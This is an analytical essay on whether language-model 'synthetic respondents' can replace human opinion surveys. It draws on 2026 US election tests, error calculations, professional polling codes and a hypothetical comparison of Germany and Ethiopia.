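Public bodies might use synthetic samples to avoid slow and expensive consultations. Imam tested his model on a transit operator's survey, and *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) cites a proposal to simulate public deliberation for democratic consultation. In neither case did a government base a decision on synthetic answers.

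Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) describe synthetic respondents as still relatively uncommon but the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. They wrote their report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters.

### Two tests in the 2026 US midterms

The United States should be one of the easiest countries to predict with a synthetic sample, because people have written so much about its voters. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a test on 14 competitive races. Verasight has a commercial interest in human surveys, but it finalized its forecasts five weeks before the election, so no model could have learned the results.

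The researchers matched a statistical description of the electorate to the 2024 result and Pew's 2026 party identification figures, then drew 1,000 personas per state from it. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. The table uses preliminary returns to compare the forecasts with polling averages from the same day.

| | Synthetic samples | Polling averages |
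|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square error, r, which gives large misses extra weight. It combines the average lean, b, with the variation in errors between states, s:

r² = b² + s².

The value of s is about 6.0 points for the synthetic samples and 5.1 for the polls. Almost half of the synthetic samples' squared error therefore came from a lean that all the states shared. Adding more personas could not have reduced that lean.

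An error of 8.3 points in the margin between two parties is an error of about 4.2 points in each party's share. A random sample of n people has a typical error of √[p(1 − p)/n], so the number of interviews that would be equally accurate is

n = p(1 − p) / e²,

where p is the true share and e is the error. In a close race, this gives about 145 interviews per state. The same formula gives about 240 for the polling averages, although they rest on far more interviews than that. Polls share biases of their own, and some voters probably changed their minds in the last five weeks.

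The synthetic respondents reproduced the direction of most differences between groups (a correlation of 0.79 with estimates from a large voter survey) but understated their size. The largest errors were for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, even though this electorate is one of the best documented in the world.

In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate method to predict the elections to the House of Representatives. They gave their personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. The personas decided in separate steps whether to vote and for whom. The method predicted a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 points in the polling average.

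That comparison uses polls rather than election results. If the House polls leaned Republican by as much as Verasight's Senate averages did, the real error would be closer to 6 points than 10. Even so, one method leaned towards Republicans and the other towards Democrats, so a user cannot correct predictions by subtracting one known political bias of language models.

### From an error to unequal representation

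Suppose 55% of the people in each of two regions would rather have a clinic than a road. A model's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points in the first region and 10 in the second. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the chance that the model reports the wrong majority is

Φ(−m / σ),

where m is the majority's distance from 50%, σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is about 5% in the first region and 31% in the second. A ministry that follows the predicted majority would therefore build the wrong thing about six times as often in the second region, although it treats both regions by the same rule.

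This example is hypothetical. Tests have documented the errors themselves, but the claim that such errors have misdirected public money remains an argument.

Porter cites a comparison with the American National Election Studies in which 48% of the relationships estimated from synthetic answers differed significantly from those estimated from human answers. Almost a third of the relationships that differed pointed in the opposite direction. A researcher using the synthetic answers could have concluded, for instance, that a characteristic makes people more supportive of a policy when it makes them less so.

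The loss of minority views in models' output is also well documented. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found, in three American surveys, that simulated publics were more polarised than real ones and less varied within each party. Their opinions on different subjects were also more closely correlated. Adding random variation did not fix this, because a real Republican who favours abortion rights does so consistently, while random variation makes a simulated one do so only on some runs. Giving each persona stable disagreements with its party helped, but only on subjects named in the persona. It remains unproven that party leaders who read such results stop listening to dissenters.

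When someone publishes a model's assumptions about a group as a finding about that group, readers can mistake stereotypes for data. The Axios story shows that simulated answers can reach readers as ordinary public opinion. The usual checks do not reliably stop invented figures. According to AAPOR (2026), an organisation admitted in August that it had made up polls as a "short-term social experiment". By then, at least one news outlet, several polling aggregators and a candidate had shared them. AAPOR does not say that a language model produced the numbers, so the case is evidence about how fake polls spread, not about synthetic samples.

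Published predictions of public opinion might change that opinion. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, worries that if politicians learn from AI what the public thinks and repeat it to the public, people's sense of political reality will rest on something artificial. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* quotes a similar warning from Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht. Both warnings are about what could happen, and polls of people can influence opinion in the same way.

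Synthetic answers could also end up in the training text of later models. 50+1 describes a loop in which models learn from polls that were themselves generated by models. Suppose 30% of a group holds a view, a model estimates 24%, and each later model learns from the previous figure and shrinks it by the same proportion. The third model would estimate about 15%. It is unknown whether this is happening. Surveying people does not fully prevent it. Ivetta and colleagues cite research in which about a third of people used AI tools to help answer survey questions.

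### Where surveys are expensive

Synthetic samples save the most money for populations that are the most expensive to interview. Rothschild and colleagues suspect that the answers are also least accurate for these populations. They did not measure this pattern, but it fits the results for poorer Americans and for Africans described earlier. The savings are small where synthetic samples are most accurate, because online panels are still fairly cheap there.

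Cuts to surveys make it more tempting to use predictions instead. Early in 2025, US cuts to foreign aid interrupted the Demographic and Health Surveys, which had collected data on health and family life in about 90 low- and middle-income countries. The surveys include a question on when a husband is justified in beating his wife. Ziaei's fine-tuned model could not replace the missing answers, because it predicted "never" for every persona on a similar question.

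Where a rough synthetic estimate seems better than none, a small survey can match or beat it. By the formula from the Senate test, if opinion is evenly divided, 25 random interviews are as accurate as a synthetic estimate that is typically off by 10 points, and 100 are as accurate as one that is typically off by 5. Interviews in poor rural areas are usually clustered because travel is expensive. Since neighbours tend to agree, a clustered survey might need twice as many interviews, which is still a small number.

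Measuring the model's error also requires interviews. Estimating it to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 400 interviews with randomly chosen people, which is worthwhile only if the researcher wants to use the model for many other questions. Hullman and colleagues warn that even then, the model could make different systematic errors on those questions.

Imperfect interviews can still be useful. Ivetta and colleagues also calculated human averages from narrow groups, such as upper-class people with only primary education. Most of these groups, some with as few as three members, came closer to the overall human average than the synthetic data did more than half the time. The result covers only four countries and 15 questions, and a sample made up entirely of online volunteers could be much further off on other subjects. Still, it suggests that a modest, imperfect survey is worth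 considering before a simulation.

### Speaking for people who were not asked

Some people think predictions could benefit groups that surveys seldom reach. Refugees and homeless people, for example, are hard and expensive, if not impossible, to sample at random, according to the European Survey Research Association's statement *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media* (2026). Rothschild and colleagues think synthetic answers might supplement human samples of such groups and show which groups deserve more interviews. If officials would otherwise overlook refugees entirely, even a rough prediction could lead them to ask what refugees need.

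William Agnew and colleagues reject this reasoning in *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024). They reviewed proposals to replace human participants in research and product development with AI, and found that the proposals usually aimed to lower costs and make data more diverse. They concluded that the proposals conflict with the purposes of involving people, which are representation, inclusion and understanding. For example, adding simulated refugees to a dataset does not give any actual refugee a say in it.

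50+1 makes a related argument about polls. It cites the political scientist Sidney Verba, who thought that polls give everyone an equal chance to take part, as democracy ideally should. On this view, which Pew's Courtney Kennedy shares, a simulation isn't a poll even when its numbers are right.

Defenders and critics of synthetic samples disagree about what it means to represent someone. Better models could settle the dispute if representation means accurate description, but not if it requires people to take part. Defenders can point out that an ordinary survey of 1,000 people also leaves out almost everyone, but everyone in the population had a chance of being selected, and those who took part could refuse a question, object to it or give an unexpected answer.

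Taking part can also change what people think. *Before You Poll with LLMs* tested models on data from America in One Room, an event at which Americans answered questions before and after receiving balanced information. The researchers gave the same information to 526 personas and compared their changes with the participants' on 72 questions. No model changed its answers the way people did. A government could therefore use a model that reproduces people's first answers about a new tax but wrongly predicts what they would think after hearing the arguments.

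The argument that people should take part themselves is a weak objection to using a model to test a questionnaire that people will answer later. It is a much stronger objection to a simulated consultation, because consultations are meant to let people influence a decision. The case for using predictions to give unsurveyed groups "some voice" is weakest where a prediction lets officials believe they have already consulted a group, since a gap in the results would at least show that the group still needs to be asked.

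### What the professional codes require

Three international or American codes cover much of the industry. None requires a researcher to report a prediction's accuracy separately for each population.

| Code | Rules on synthetic answers | Information about particular groups |
|---|---|---|
| AAPOR, amended in June 2026 | Do not call AI-generated data a poll or survey. Disclose how the answers were generated and validated. | Number of respondents behind each group's estimate, on request |
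| ICC/ESOMAR, 2025 | Disclose the use of synthetic data and the extent of human oversight. | Known or suspected biases and possible gaps in representation |
| WAPOR, 2021 | None | Limits in coverage and the size of each reported group |

AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) has the most specific requirements. Researchers must state the number of human responses, describe what the AI did, and explain how they checked its output. But they may report that validation information is unknown or unavailable, so they can comply without having tested the model on anyone. According to AAPOR's summary of the changes (2026), the rapid spread of AI was a main reason for the revision, and AAPOR will no longer review the code on a fixed five-year cycle.

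The market research code, ICC/ESOMAR (2025), comes closer to covering accuracy gaps. ESOMAR is a worldwide association of research companies and professionals, and more than 60 associations recognise the code. The code requires researchers to be open about any bias they know of or suspect, so a researcher who knew that a model predicted rural women's opinions poorly would have to disclose it. But it does not require them to look for such a bias, so researchers who never test the model on rural women have little to report.

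WAPOR (2021), the code of the World Association for Public Opinion Research, does not mention AI, but its rule on coverage is still useful. It requires researchers to report when political violence, weather or government restrictions kept them from reaching part of the population. A synthetic sample hides such gaps because a model can generate answers for a region that no interviewer can enter.

Other rules work indirectly. ESRA advises journalists not to report a poll unless the agency discloses whom it could have selected, how it made the selection, and how many people it invited and surveyed. For a fully synthetic sample, the number of people surveyed is zero. The 2026 revision of ISO 20252, a standard that more than 400 research agencies are certified to meet, adds requirements on AI policies and monitoring, according to Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO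 20252*.

A small addition to these codes would cover accuracy gaps. Next to each group's result, researchers could report the model's measured error for that group and the number of people it was measured on, or write "untested" if there is no measurement. Clients would then see which results are backed by evidence.

### Matching the evidence to the use

In the paper *Fake Plastic Voters* (2026), Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, and his colleagues propose rules for political parties' use of simulated focus groups. Novelli told Karpas that a party should first ask what a focus group is for. If the aim is to learn how voters make sense of politics, the party should not use a simulation, because simulations miss the silences and embarrassment that make human focus groups informative.

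If the party instead wants to choose between messages or positions, whether to use a simulation also depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, whether the party could reverse the decision, and how closely the simulation resembles real voters. Using one for internal brainstorming carries almost no risk, but using one to decide whether to join an alliance is too risky. Asking a chatbot to invent a voter is the weakest option. A digital twin may be the most accurate, but it raises legal problems and takes a lot of computing. Novelli prefers a middle option, personas that match the statistical make-up of a population without copying anyone.

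These rules are sensible for a political party, which bears the consequences of many of its own mistakes. A ministry or an aid agency should also ask who else an error would harm, and should demand more evidence when those people had no part in choosing the method.

Rothschild and colleagues offer four criteria that apply to any user. The model should do the intended task (validity) and do it accurately enough (performance). Its results should hold under reasonable changes to the prompt or model (sensitivity), and repeating the procedure should give similar results (reliability). Researchers should set the acceptable error before they see the predictions. They should set it for each group, not just for the average, to protect the worst-served population.

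The table applies these ideas to six uses, ordered roughly by the evidence they require.

| Use | Evidence needed first | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a questionnaire | A person's review of each problem the model finds | Before choosing the final wording, which people from the smaller groups should also test |
| Deciding whom to interview more | Earlier errors for each group | If the plan would reduce interviews with a group nobody has tested |
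| Filling in missing answers | Errors on deliberately hidden answers, by group | If a regression is more accurate |
| Forecasting a vote | Forecasts made before earlier votes in the same country | If polls or the last result do better |
| Estimating opinion with a human correction | A random sample answering the same question | If the model adds no precision |
| Replacing a survey | Errors on several new questions for every reported group, and a date for the next human survey | If any group exceeds the error limit or remains untested |

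People who skip a survey question may differ from those who answer it, so a model that accurately predicts known answers hidden from it as a test can still be wrong about the missing ones. Ordinary statistical methods have this problem too, but with a language model it is harder to see which assumptions the predictions of missing answers depend on.

The requirements in the last row are deliberately high, and the midterm results suggest that synthetic samples do not yet meet them even for American voters. If the participation argument is right, evidence of accuracy would not be enough to justify using these samples in a formal public consultation.

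### The same question in Germany and Ethiopia

Suppose the governments of Germany and Ethiopia each want to know whether people would accept a higher fuel tax. Both could use a model to check the questionnaire for confusing wording and routing errors. In Germany, a few trial interviews would then probably catch most of what the model missed. In Ethiopia, the questionnaire would need versions in Amharic, Oromo and other languages, and speakers of each should explain in their own words what they think the questions mean. If the model finds no problems in the Oromo version, that provides little reassurance unless someone has tested the model on Oromo surveys.

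A German researcher could estimate opinion by building personas from a recent survey and testing the model on earlier questions about taxes and energy. The data are good enough to measure errors separately for East Germans, people on low incomes and voters without a party, whom GPT-3.5 predicted badly. But the model can add little to such good data, because the last survey is hard to beat and a government that needs an answer quickly can ask an existing random panel. ESRA considers such panels better suited than quick opt-in surveys to measuring opinion just after a major event. A synthetic sample might be reasonable for comparing twenty versions of a leaflet, as long as people judge the final two or three.

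Ethiopia has far fewer surveys, so predictions could save more money there, but the evidence is weaker. Ziaei's fine-tuned model was more accurate for Ethiopians than for Americans, so an official might trust it in Ethiopia. But its predictions left out most of the disagreement among Ethiopians, so an official who relied on them could overlook the people who cannot afford the tax.

The government would do better to pay for 400 interviews, ten in each of 40 randomly chosen places. If people in the same place tend to agree, with a correlation of 0.1 between their answers, the sample is as precise as

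400 / [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1],

or about 210 independent interviews. Its margin of error would be about 7 points and its typical error about 3.4. A synthetic sample could compete only if its own typical error was smaller than that. Verasight's was about 4.2 points in the United States, with far more information about the voters.

Four hundred interviews are enough for a national figure but not for a figure for every region. If the government needs regional figures, it should interview more people where the tax would hurt most, even if those places are expensive to reach. Where fighting keeps interviewers out, the results should leave that region blank rather than give a predicted figure.
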